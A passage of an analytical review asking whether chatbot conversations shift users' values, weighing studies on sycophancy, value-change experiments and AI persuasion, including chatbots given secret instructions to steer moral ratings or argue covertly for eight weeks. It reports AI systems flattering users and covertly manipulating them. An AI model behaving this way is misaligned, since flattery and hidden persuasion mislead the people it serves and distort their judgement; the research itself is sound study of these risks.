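Longer replies show the same tendency. Cheng, Yu and colleagues used a test they built, ELEPHANT, to compare eight models with human advisers on 3,027 requests for personal advice. The models offered emotional reassurance in 76 per cent of replies, against 22 per cent for the humans, and accepted the user's framing of the problem in 90 per cent, against 60 per cent. One person who had nearly been hit by a car while longboarding asked how to become more fearless. Accepting that framing would mean offering tips on fearlessness, but a human adviser replied that fear is a valuable friend.

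The reassurance figure is the less informative of the two. *FIGS* (2026), a rival test, objects that ELEPHANT counts warmth as sycophancy, although an adviser can acknowledge that someone is hurt without agreeing that they were right. In one comparison, ELEPHANT's reassurance measure flagged both of two contrasting replies, and only its framing measure distinguished them. Deliberately cold replies passed ELEPHANT, but most failed the FIGS standard for appropriate reassurance.

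Chatbots adapt their manner as well as their opinions to the user. Xing, Niu and Srivastava (2025), in *Chameleon LLMs*, had chatbots talk at length with simulated users of different characters and measured the chatbots' personalities before and after. Agreeableness, extraversion and conscientiousness changed readily in response to the user, while emotional stability and intellect changed less. The study measured personality and had no human users, so it is only indirect evidence about whether chatbots adapt their values.

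When researchers count values directly, mirroring looks less common. In *Values in the Wild*, Claude and the user expressed the same value in 20.1 per cent of the conversations in which Claude supported a value the user had expressed, 15.3 per cent of those in which it reframed one, and 1.2 per cent of those in which it strongly resisted. The true rates are probably higher, because a user may imply a value without stating it, and the study would then count it as Claude's alone. Even so, Claude expressed about four values per conversation, and many of them were probably its own. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026), which tested eight models on 78 moral dilemmas, also describes models both resisting and following users' cues.

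### What agreement does to users

People like chatbots that agree with them. Eder and colleagues had 1,000 British adults spend three to five minutes discussing a topic, such as higher taxes for the rich, with a version of GPT-5 that argued for or against it. Participants rated the chatbot as more competent, trustworthy, warm and persuasive when it shared their opinion. Given the choice, many people would presumably pick a chatbot that shares their opinions.

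But their opinions moved more when the chatbot disagreed with them. Beutler found the same pattern with patients and therapists, and regression to the mean could produce it here too. A drift toward the average would look like persuasion if the chatbot argued the other side and like resistance if it argued the same side. Because the chatbot's side was chosen at random, these movements should cancel out across the sample. Regression therefore can't explain why participants moved, on average, about 0.2 points toward the chatbot's side on a five-point scale. This suggests that a chatbot with a view of its own can change people's opinions even if they would have preferred one that agreed.

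Users may get the effects of an agreeable chatbot without looking for one. Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, describes an experiment by Hall and Hart in which 438 people discussed their own relationship problems with a chatbot that validated them, one that challenged them, or a popular chatbot with its ordinary settings. People enjoyed the validating chatbot more and were more eager to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more and wrote longer, more developed messages. The ordinary chatbot had nearly the same effects as the validating one.

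Researchers disagree about how users react when a chatbot contradicts them. In *What's the Difference?* (2026), people tentatively diagnosed their own symptoms and then received an AI's opinion. Agreement raised their confidence more than contradiction lowered it, although some people dropped their own diagnosis for the AI's. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) reports experiments in which an AI tried to change people's minds. Those who thought they were talking to a person argued back, which led them to think of more reasons for their original opinion. Those who knew it was an AI argued less and were easier to persuade, apparently because they saw no point in convincing it. The difference shrank when the researchers told people that the AI could change its mind.

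These findings are compatible. People may give an AI's disagreement less weight than its agreement, but still more than they would give the same arguments from a human opponent. If so, chatbots can influence users by disagreeing with them, and this influence is limited mainly by how seldom they disagree.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that eleven models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. They then had 2,405 Americans take part in three experiments about quarrels. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or one that disagreed more readily. The sycophantic version endorsed users about as often as commercial chatbots do.

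After eight turns of conversation, those who had talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves 1.03 points more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, and 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more. In another experiment, people read identical advice labelled as coming from either a person or an AI, and the label made no difference to how right they felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship.

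Every group in the live experiment had a conversation, so the experiment can't show whether the sycophantic chatbot made people surer of themselves, the other chatbot made them less sure, or both. The researchers also asked about only one conflict, and a person can decide not to apologise to her sister without coming to value family less.

Chatbots that agree with users can also push their political attitudes further apart. The finding in the title of *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* comes from three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four models. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, adds that participants considered the sycophantic chatbots unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased. This mistake matters because, in one of the experiments by Cheng, Lee and colleagues,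 sycophantic advice had a stronger effect on people who thought its source was objective. If values respond as these attitudes did, mirroring users' values would increase the differences between people, not just preserve them.

Some of the effects may accumulate. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, draws on five studies with 3,075 people, one lasting three weeks, and concludes that sycophantic chatbots change how users approach their closest relationships.

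### How a chatbot can do both

Suppose Marta and Tom are brother and sister, and their father drinks and insults them both at family meals. Each asks a chatbot whether to stop seeing him. Marta writes that she is tired of forgiving him. Tom writes that a son doesn't abandon his father. The table gives three kinds of reply, all invented.

| Kind of reply | To Marta | To Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Expresses the chatbot's values | "Decide what behaviour you will accept, and leave if he goes beyond it." | "Decide what behaviour you will accept, and leave if he goes beyond it." |
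| Mirrors the user | "You've forgiven him often enough. You don't owe him another chance." | "He's still your father, and standing by him is the right thing to do." |
| Does both | "You're right to stop seeing him. You need to protect your own peace." | "You're right to keep seeing him, as long as you protect your own peace." |

In the first reply, the chatbot recommends neither staying nor leaving, but it asks both Marta and Tom to decide by what they are willing to accept. A chatbot with other values might have asked them both what their father needs. The mirroring replies share no value, and would leave Marta surer of her independence and Tom surer of his duty.

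In the last row, Tom and Marta both hear that they are right, but Tom's duty now has a condition he never mentioned. If he has many conversations like this, he may keep visiting his father but gradually give more weight to how much the visits burden him. A survey question about whether people should cut off a difficult parent would show him and Marta as far apart as ever, while a values questionnaire might show that both had moved in the same direction.

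This could explain why different methods give different impressions of chatbots. Klem and Peters counted verdicts, which often agreed with the user. Huang and colleagues recorded the considerations in each reply and found some that recurred whenever people asked about relationships. Their category of reframing fits the mixed reply well, because Claude acknowledged what the user cared about and then introduced something else.

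Sycophantic replies may also lean in the same direction across users, because siding with a user is different from mirroring the user's values. Cheng, Lee and colleagues give the example of someone who says "I think I did something wrong" and is told "You did what's right for you". If Tom stopped visiting and felt guilty, his guilt would show that he values duty. A reply that mirrored his values would take that duty seriously, while a sycophantic one would tell him that he has nothing to feel guilty about, supporting what he did at the expense of what he values.

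In the paper's preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) also found that the sycophantic version of their chatbot was less likely than the non-sycophantic one to mention the other person in the conflict or consider that person's point of view. The analysis was exploratory, and the researchers had instructed that version to be sycophantic. But if commercial chatbots do the same, both people in a conflict will hear less about each other, and users with opposite opinions will all be encouraged to put themselves first, even if no developer chose to promote that value.

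### Verdict on premise 3

Premise 3 is that chatbots express values of their own and that these values lean in the same direction. This is probably true of the considerations that the leading American chatbots raise, but often false of their verdicts. A chatbot will usually support a side the user has already taken, so users are unlikely to converge on particular moral questions. They could still converge in how much weight they give their own needs relative to their obligations to others.

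The evidence that chatbots lean toward the same values is weaker than the evidence that they are sycophantic. The questionnaire results are consistent, but a paragraph of instructions can change a chatbot's answers, and the largest study of real conversations covers one company's older models. A better test would give several current chatbots the same dilemmas from users who lean opposite ways, and record which considerations each chatbot raises that the user had not.

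## Whether a single conversation changes a user's values

Premise 4 is that users' values move in the direction of the chatbot's. Two experiments from 2026 report changes after five or ten minutes of conversation. How surprising these changes are depends on how much people's values vary anyway and how easily other things change them.

### How much values normally change

Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, followed 1,599 Dutch people aged 16 and over for twelve years and asked them the same questions about values seven times. A correlation of 1 between two questionnaires would mean that people kept the same rank in how much they cared about a value. The average correlation was 0.53 between consecutive questionnaires, which were one to three years apart, and 0.44 between the first and the last.

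These correlations are close together, although they look low for something stable. If the 0.53 reflected only real changes in people's rank order, and those changes had continued at the same rate, the correlation after six intervals would have been about 0.02 (0.53 to the sixth power). Most of the movement between questionnaires must therefore be measurement error or passing mood, and the underlying order changes slowly.

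Young adults' values change more than older adults' do. Leijen and colleagues also compared each person's ranking of nine values in 2008 with their ranking in 2020. The average correlation was 0.64 for baby boomers and 0.48 for Millennials. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, which used German surveys that began in 1990, found correlations of about 0.5 when participants were in their twenties and generally higher ones by their forties. Young adults are also the age group that uses chatbots most for emotional support.

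Experimenters can change how people rate their values in a single session. *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks* (Russo, Danioni and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 25 experiments on changing values, mostly with university students, and found small to medium effects on average. Such effects are measured by *d*, the size of a difference in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

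Some of the interventions were very small. In one experiment, students in China looked at ten pictures of either Western or Chinese culture. Those who saw the Western pictures then gave more importance to values with a personal focus (d = 0.40), and those who saw the Chinese pictures gave more importance to values with a social focus (d = 0.43). In another experiment, adolescents aged 13 to 15 watched scenes from the film *Into the Wild* and afterwards rated conservation values lower.

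Only two of the research teams checked whether the change lasted. Arieli, Grant and Sagiv spent half an hour trying to make students care more about other people. The students read evidence that people are kinder than most of us think, ticked off kind things they had done, described one of them, and wrote an essay to persuade others that kindness matters. The immediate effect was 0.53, and in a further experiment with 58 students, an effect of 0.43 remained after four weeks. In Hirose's study, participants imagined how it would feel to live up to each value. Many ratings rose, but after three months the increase remained for only three values. As with the therapy studies, journals' preference for positive results may have inflated all these figures.

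The effect of one session can therefore last for weeks. But unlike most people's conversations with a chatbot, that half-hour exercise promoted the same value throughout and required the students to argue for it in their own words.

### Verdicts, salient values and changed values

Suppose Nadia spends ten minutes discussing a job offer with a chatbot and ends up more inclined to accept it. She may only have changed her mind about this offer. Or the conversation may have made her think about achievement, so that for a while she would give it more weight in other decisions too. Russo and colleagues explain such temporary changes by links in memory, through which a cue brings a value to mind, so that someone who answers a questionnaire just then rates that value higher than usual. A third possibility is that Nadia has come to care more about achievement in general and would still put it first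 next month, when her employer asks her to work weekends.

Researchers can tell these apart by asking about things the conversation did not cover, and by asking again later.

| What changed | Does it affect answers on other subjects? | Is it still there weeks later? |
|---|---|---|
| A verdict on one case | No | Perhaps |
| A value that is temporarily salient | Yes | No |
| The person's values | Yes | Yes |

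### A chatbot with instructions to persuade

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults at the University of Hong Kong to judge eight events. In one, a manager promotes a relative who performs poorly. In another, a teacher hits a pupil's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class. Participants rated how immoral each act was from 1 to 9 and how much punishment it deserved. After rating an event, they talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the event again. The chatbot discussed four of the events. For the other four, the controls, it chatted about something harmless, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs.

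The chatbot, which ran on a model from the Chinese company ByteDance, had secret instructions to change the participant's rating of the act. If the rating was above 5, the chatbot was to lower it by bringing up points such as the motives of the person who did the act or the pressure they were under. If the rating was below 5, it was to raise it by dwelling on foreseeable harm or neglected duties. At exactly 5, it picked a direction at random. It was to use questions and comparisons, present itself as a neutral "ethics dialogue coach", and never reveal which way it was trying to move the rating.

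Forty-seven of the participants rated the events again about two weeks later. Only 26 of them had events of both kinds, and the table gives their average ratings.

| Conversation | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot argued for leniency | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| The chatbot argued for strictness | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| The chatbot talked about something else | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

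Among all 47, ratings in the leniency condition fell from 7.48 to 6.98 and then to 6.81. Teng and colleagues say the effect grew stronger over the two weeks, but the changes between the second and third ratings were too small to distinguish from chance.

The chatbot always pushed ratings toward the middle of the scale, which is also where regression to the mean would take them. In the main comparison, the control events don't rule out regression as an explanation for the change, because they include high and low ratings together. Regression among the high ratings would cancel out regression among the low ones, leaving the average near 5.4.

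Regression to the mean could be large here. If two ratings of the same event correlate at 0.7 and the overall average rating is 5.4, events that people first rated 7.49 will average about 6.9 the second time, and events they first rated 3.19 will average about 3.9. That would explain the whole shift toward leniency and a little under half of the shift toward strictness. Nobody knows the true correlation for these events, so this calculation only shows that the problem is serious.

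In a supplementary analysis, Teng and colleagues split the control events into those participants had rated above 5 and those they had rated below 5. Neither group's ratings changed significantly within the session, while the ratings of events the chatbot had discussed did. The difference was clear for strictness (p = 0.008) and only just significant for leniency (p = 0.045).

This is reasonable evidence of an immediate effect, but not necessarily of persuasion. Discussing the manager for five minutes gives a participant a reason to reconsider her rating, and a fresh judgement of an extreme case will tend to be less extreme. A participant who talked about cats and dogs instead will probably remember the 8 she gave the manager and repeat it. To separate persuasion from the effect of reconsidering, the experiment would have needed a chatbot that discussed the events without pushing in either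 direction.

The evidence that the effect lasted is weaker. By the two-week follow-up, ratings of the control events that had started high had fallen significantly, as expected from regression to the mean. Ratings of the events the chatbot had discussed did not fall significantly further. Teng and colleagues take this as a sign that the persuasion had held, but they compared the second rating with the third, and the more important comparison is between the first and the third. If the high-rated control events went from 7.5 to 7.5 to 7.0, and the discussed events went from 7.5 to 7.1 to 7.0, the supplementary tests would give the same results even though the conversations made no difference after two weeks. The published analysis doesn't rule this out. For strictness, the equivalent test was not significant, although the shift itself was much larger.

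Even if the changes lasted, they were changes in how participants judged particular events. Participants rated the same eight events each time, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have judged others. The direction of the chatbot's arguments also depended on the participant's first answer. It might have argued that a judge who takes a friend's case is behaving worse than the participant thought, and ten minutes later that a manager who promotes a relative is behaving better. A participant persuaded both times would have become stricter about one case of favouritism and more lenient about the other, and might well care about fairness as much as before.

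The ratings of punishment also suggest a narrow effect. They moved modestly in the chatbot's direction by one measure immediately after the conversations, but this overall effect had disappeared two weeks later. At the follow-up, participants wanted more punishment for the acts the chatbot had condemned, but not less for the acts it had excused. Teng and colleagues point out that the instructions targeted immorality, and that punishment is a separate judgement. Someone whose values had shifted would probably still change her view of both.

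Participants found the persuasive chatbot about as likeable and convincing as the one that made small talk. Teng and colleagues conclude that participants were unaware of the influence. That may be right, but people can notice that a chatbot is steering them and still like it.

### Moral advice and suggested sentences

Experiments on moral advice avoid the problem of regression when researchers randomly assign which way the advice goes. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, ran such an experiment two weeks after ChatGPT's release. They asked ChatGPT in several wordings whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, and got answers on both sides. They then showed one of these answers to American participants who had to judge a version of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless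 someone diverts it toward one person or pushes a stranger into its path.

The advice influenced participants' judgements in both versions. Most approved of pushing the stranger if the advice was in favour, and most disapproved if it was against. The effect was nearly the same whether the researchers attributed the advice to ChatGPT or to a human moral adviser. Eighty per cent of participants said they would have reached the same judgement without the advice. But the judgements participants said they would have made without it also varied with the advice they had read, so many of them must have been wrong about this.

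Krügel and colleagues recruited 1,851 people but analysed only the 767 who could correctly say who had advised them and what the advice was. If those who followed the advice also remembered it better, the results exaggerate its influence. The model they tested is long out of date, and few users ever have to choose between one death and five. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) extended the work to other decisions and again found that ChatGPT's advice influenced people much as an expert's did. Some decisions were harder to influence, particularly those based on negative emotions.

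More recent studies have examined why people follow such advice. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) used everyday dilemmas between self-interest and helping others, which are closer to what people ask chatbots about. In their first study, participants considered human advisers more trustworthy than AI ones but were equally persuaded by both. In the second, participants first dealt with a chatbot that gave either sensible or irrelevant answers, but the quality of those answers made no difference to how much they followed its later advice. In the third, the chatbot gave good reasons for its recommendation, absurd ones or none. People were no more persuaded by good reasons than by none, and absurd reasons seemed to make the advice less persuasive. *Justification optional*, an experiment with 1,269 people, also found that participants accepted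 advice with an ethical justification no more readily than advice without one.

A recommendation without reasons gives a user little to apply beyond the case at hand. If a chatbot only tells Nadia to refuse the job and she does, she gains no new principle for her next decision, as she would if it persuaded her that promotions are seldom worth a strained relationship. The advice experiments are good evidence that people defer to chatbots on particular questions, but such deference is little evidence of whether people adopt the values behind the advice.

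Chatbots can also influence opinions by helping people write. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, ran two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about public issues with an AI that suggested text favouring one side. In a survey afterwards, participants' own attitudes had moved toward that side, and most had not noticed the bias. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, the issues included the death penalty, standardised tests and voting rights for felons.

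Rahman and colleagues add that in this research, warning people about the bias didn't protect them, and the interactive assistant changed attitudes more than the same suggestions did as plain text. One possible explanation is that people partly infer what they think from what they have just written. Still, these are attitudes to particular policies, which can change without any change in values.

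### A chatbot with instructions to stay neutral

The experiment by Rahman and colleagues measured values themselves. They recruited 200 American adults and gave each three dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts. In each dilemma, the writer's own interests conflict with obligations to other people. One is the job offer that Nadia's story is based on. In another, an 18-year-old wants to use his sports scholarship to become a personal trainer, while his stepfather wants him to study law for the sake of the family's reputation. In the third, a 23-year-old who does most of the caring for a disabled sibling has signed a lease two hours away as the family's money is running out.

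In each of three rounds, participants wrote advice on a dilemma and then rated 19 of the 57 portraits in Schwartz's revised questionnaire, a different set each time. The first and third rounds involved no AI. In the second, 150 participants discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes before writing their advice. The researchers instructed the chatbot to act as a thinking partner and not to recommend anything or promote any value. The other 50 read a fixed text of about 350 words, which the researchers had compiled from the same three models' answers. This text only restated considerations already in the post.

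The main measure was how highly people rated personal-focus values (openness to change and self-enhancement) minus how highly they rated social-focus values (conservation and self-transcendence). At first, all four groups rated the social-focus values slightly higher. After the conversations, the three chatbot groups rated the personal-focus values higher.

| Chatbot | Extra shift toward personal focus (six-point scale) | Effect size (d) |
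|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| Claude | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Gemini | 0.31 | 0.37 |

The shifts in the table are relative to the group that read the fixed text. Because the researchers assigned participants to groups at random, regression to the mean should have affected all the groups equally. Adjusting for participants' first scores did not change the result.

Almost all of the shift came from self-enhancement, which covers achievement and power. Participants reported caring more about success, while their raw ratings for self-transcendence, which covers concern for other people, hardly moved. Self-transcendence seemed to fall after each person's average rating was subtracted because the balance between the two had changed.

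The effect is about as large as that of showing students in China ten pictures of Western culture. This makes it believable, since value ratings evidently respond to slight influences, and also less alarming. It is still notable because most earlier experimenters tried to change particular values, while these chatbots had instructions not to promote any.

The shift had nearly disappeared by the next round, which took participants about six minutes. The chatbot groups then differed from the control group by between −0.06 and +0.08 points. About a third of the narrowing came from the control group drifting toward personal focus, perhaps from thinking about three such dilemmas in a row. The rest came from the chatbot groups moving back. With 50 people in each group, the margin of error for each chatbot is roughly a quarter of a point, so the study could have missed a small remaining effect.

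In terms of the earlier distinction, this looks like a value made temporarily salient. The portraits in the questionnaire don't mention jobs in other cities or sports scholarships, so the effect extended beyond participants' opinions about the dilemma, but it disappeared when the subject changed. Rahman and colleagues interpret it similarly and compare it to a magnet that briefly deflects a compass. They did not score whether participants advised the writers to put themselves first, so the experiment doesn't show whether the shift affected anyone's advice.

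The cause of the shift is less clear. The participants who talked to a chatbot spent a median of 3.7 minutes longer on that round than those who read the fixed text, and they had to put their own thoughts into words. Thinking about values can be enough to change how people rate them, as happened in some of the experiments in Russo and colleagues' review when people listed reasons for and against a value. Ten minutes spent talking with a friend or writing in a notebook might have had the same effect.

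It is also uncertain whether people moved toward the chatbots' values. Rahman and colleagues connect the direction of the change to the Western lean that models show on questionnaires, and the close agreement between three companies' products fits that explanation. But they did not measure the values that the chatbots expressed in these conversations. Discussing a problem for longer may also lead people who give advice to pay more attention to the interests of the person asking. Giving participants versions of the same chatbot that express different values, as suggested earlier, would help settle this. There is some evidence that people's self-concept can move toward a chatbot. In an experiment that Rahman and colleagues cite, people's descriptions of their own personality moved toward the traits a chatbot displayed.

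Liking the chatbot did not explain the shift either. Participants rated all three chatbots favourably, but those who rated theirs higher did not shift significantly more. Participants also reused words and ideas from their own conversation when they wrote their advice, though they seldom copied more than a word or two in a row. Those who reused the most were not those whose values shifted the most, so this process, which may explain the results with writing assistants, doesn't seem to explain the shift here.

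Although the groups moved in the same direction, their members did not detectably converge on the same ranking of values, and their advice became no more alike. However, by the last round, people in the chatbot groups differed less than before in how strongly they preferred some values to others, while those in the control group differed more. Two people can become more alike in this respect and still disagree about whether achievement or loyalty comes first, if both preferences weaken.

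### Whether premise 4 holds

Premise 4 has some support if "values" means the priorities people report within minutes of a conversation. Three widely used chatbots shifted these priorities in the same direction, even when instructed to stay neutral. But no study has shown that a single ordinary conversation changes the values people hold weeks later, and the best available test suggests that most of the effect fades almost immediately.

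Teng and colleagues' participants changed their ratings of particular acts, which is less than the paper's title suggests, and part of that change may be regression to the mean. The half-hour kindness exercise is a better reason to take lasting change seriously. A chatbot could easily lead someone through the same four tasks, and a developer or user could instruct it to do so, but it is unknown whether this would work as well as the original exercise.

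The existing experiments also leave out the people most relevant to the worry, those who bring their own problems to a chatbot. Rahman and colleagues' participants advised strangers, and Teng and colleagues' judged fictional wrongdoers. Someone who asks a chatbot about her own marriage has more at stake. She may resist its influence because she knows the situation better than the chatbot does, or be more open to influence because she is upset and wants an answer. To find out, researchers would need to measure such people's values before the conversation and some weeks after it, and compare them with similar people who had to wait for one.

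## Whether influence lasts and builds up over repeated conversations

Premise 5 is that the shift in users' values lasts or builds up over repeated conversations. Most of the shift that Rahman and colleagues measured disappeared within minutes. But people who use a chatbot for support often return, perhaps before the effect of the last conversation has fully worn off. How much the effect builds up then depends on retention, the share of an immediate change that remains later. The best measurements of retention come from political persuasion experiments, in which researchers instruct a chatbot to change people's minds.

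### How long deliberate persuasion lasts

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved them 11.8 points further than a control group, and a version from seven months earlier moved them 8.6 points further. Conversation with GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word persuasive message from the same model, and the difference was 52 per cent for GPT-4.5.

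A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants still showed 36 to 42 per cent of the immediate effect. This makes it unlikely that they were only trying to please the researchers.

People may be harder to persuade on subjects they care more about. According to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*, a six-minute conversation about the candidates in an American presidential election moved support by nearly 4 points out of 100. That is more than a typical political advertisement does, but less than half the effect GPT-4o had on opinions about policy issues in Britain.

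*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues and spent about eight hours preparing, but AI moved people's opinions 4.6 points further than they did. Forty-three of the debaters then spent another eight hours practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place. Afterwards, the AI still moved opinions 4.1 points further than they did.

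The AI's advantage disappeared when the researchers limited it to a debater's length and speed, about 50 words a message with a minute and a half between messages. Without these limits, it wrote nearly 300 words a message almost instantly and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 under the limits. Its advantage seems to have come mostly from supplying more material.

In September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, 2,782 participants rated the same statements again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about a seventh of its original size, though given the margin of error, as little as 3 per cent or as much as a quarter may have remained. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

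Together, the two follow-ups suggest that persuasion fades quickly at first and then slowly. If an effect fell to 40 per cent of its original size in the first month and kept fading at that rate, only about a ten-thousandth of it would remain after ten months. The studies used different models and issues, so the comparison is rough, but a small part of the change may be close to permanent.

### Why emotional support differs from argument

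The chatbots in these experiments persuaded people mainly with facts or apparent facts. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested eight sets of instructions. Telling the model to provide information produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. The methods that increased persuasion also made the models less accurate.

The methods most like emotional support did badly. Deep canvassing, in which the persuader listens without judging and invites the other person to talk about their own experience, was less effective than the simple instruction to be persuasive. So was moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of values the listener already holds. Giving the model information about the participant added less than half a point. In the contest with debaters, human persuaders who relied on stories, open questions or their partner's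 values also did no better than those who relied on facts.

Facts can change an opinion about a policy because such opinions depend partly on beliefs, but they can't settle how much a person should value achievement relative to loyalty. A chatbot offering emotional support can also make fewer checkable claims, since much of the conversation is about how the user feels. The large effects of political argument are therefore a poor basis for predicting the effects of emotional support.

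A chatbot can change people's beliefs without trying to persuade them. *Just the Facts* (2026) examined why conversations with AI make people less inclined to believe conspiracy theories. The effect was much weaker when the AI had to persuade people without using evidence or reasoned counterargument. But when the AI wasn't told to persuade and only provided relevant facts and counterarguments, belief still fell by 11.6 points on a 100-point scale. Telling participants beforehand that the AI would try to persuade them didn't reliably reduce the effect. A user who asks an ordinary question may therefore be about as open to influence as one in a debate.

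Later conversations can also undo the effect of earlier ones, so influence can build up only if the conversations mostly push in the same direction. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and had a chatbot argue for or against it. In the first experiment, belief rose by 13.6 points when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. The participants whose belief had risen then had a second conversation, in which the AI corrected the false claims. Their belief dropped by 19.2 points, to below where it had started.

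That experiment also gives some evidence that influence spreads beyond the subject discussed. In exploratory analyses, participants' belief in other conspiracy theories moved in the same direction, although the chatbot had not discussed them. Similarly, Rahman and colleagues' participants rated values differently after discussing a particular dilemma. But people who come to trust official accounts a little less will find many conspiracy theories more plausible, which is a change in their beliefs rather than their values.

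### Changing what people do

A chatbot may affect people's actions more easily than their outlook. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI models encouraged British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Conversations of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

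The versions of the conversation that changed attitudes most were not the ones that led the most people to sign. In the two experiments, the correlations between these effects were 0.05 and 0.18, neither distinguishable from zero. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes but the least effective of eight ways to get them to sign. Helping people plan when and how they would act led more people to sign. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause, so the chatbot mostly turned existing support into action.

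This is closer to what happens in a conversation about a personal problem. If Nadia already leans toward the new job, a chatbot can help her draft the acceptance and work out what to tell her partner, and she may accept an offer she would otherwise have let lapse. Her values need not have changed by then, but several years in a demanding job among ambitious colleagues might change them. A questionnaire a month after the conversation would miss this indirect effect.

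Ordinary advice can have a similar effect on spending. *What Would Jeeves Do?* (Gorodnichenko and Heil, 2026) reports a study of about 4,000 Americans, some of whom spent up to five minutes discussing inflation and their household budget with an AI assistant. The assistant generally advised people to cut back, though no one had designed it to promote thrift. Its advice changed how their expectations about inflation affected their planned and actual spending, but did little to change their understanding of inflation. It is unknown whether any of them came to value thrift more.

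Effects on actions can fade too. The contest with human persuaders included an experiment in which participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who talked to the AI gave 21 pence more than a control group, and those who talked to professional fundraisers gave 7 pence more. About four and a half months later, participants made a new decision about donating, and the researchers could no longer detect either effect.

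### From paid experiments to everyday use

Most of these participants were paid to talk with a persuader. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into two steps, in which a person first receives a message and then accepts it. An experiment nearly guarantees that people receive the message. Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that outside the laboratory, getting people to receive a message is often harder than getting them to accept it.

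Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, describes a campaign in the American midterm elections that used chatbots to text voters. Only 1.7 per cent of the voters it contacted replied, and 10 to 20 per cent of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more, which is two or three in every thousand contacted. Tadepalli also notes that Republicans paid for about 90 per cent of the AI-generated advertising and then did worse than the polls had predicted, although many other things affect an election.

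Campaigns have difficulty getting people to engage with their messages, but people who use a chatbot for support start the conversation themselves, read the replies and often want to be told what to do. The low response to campaign messages is therefore little reassurance that a chatbot won't influence them. How far a chatbot can influence people who already use it for other purposes matters more.

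The closest test so far is a field experiment that Kalla (2026) reports in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. Kalla randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that argued against their existing view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally, without revealing its purpose. A comparison group used the unmodified chatbot. The third group also used the unmodified chatbot, then had a single conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them.

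After eight weeks, the hidden persuasion had moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a question with only two possible answers, the effects were 1 and 21 percentage points. If the groups were similar in size, the margin of error for the hidden persuasion's 0.034 is probably between 0.06 and 0.09 standard deviations, so the true effect may be zero and is unlikely to be much above 0.1.

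This is good evidence that influence in everyday use can be slight even when a chatbot is instructed to change its users' values and has two months to do it. An ordinary chatbot has no such instruction, so its effect may be even smaller. The comparison favours the open conversation, because it came after the period of ordinary use and its effect had less time to fade. But even if only 40 per cent of that effect lasted a month, the remainder would still be about four times as large as the effect of eight weeks of hidden persuasion.

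There are also good reasons not to apply the result directly to emotional support. A particular economic policy comes up only occasionally in most people's conversations, and some participants may hardly have discussed it. Values come up often when people talk about their families, careers and regrets. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave her husband is also inviting open advice, so her conversation is more like the one that had the large effect.

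A further limitation is that everyone in the experiment used a chatbot. Comparing the three groups shows the added effect of the hidden arguments, but not any influence the unmodified chatbot had on all of them. If eight weeks of ordinary use had made every participant a little more concerned with personal success, the comparison would not have revealed it.

### Longer trials of personal and emotional use

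Researchers have also followed people who talk to chatbots about their own lives for weeks. These trials have mostly examined loneliness, wellbeing and dependence.

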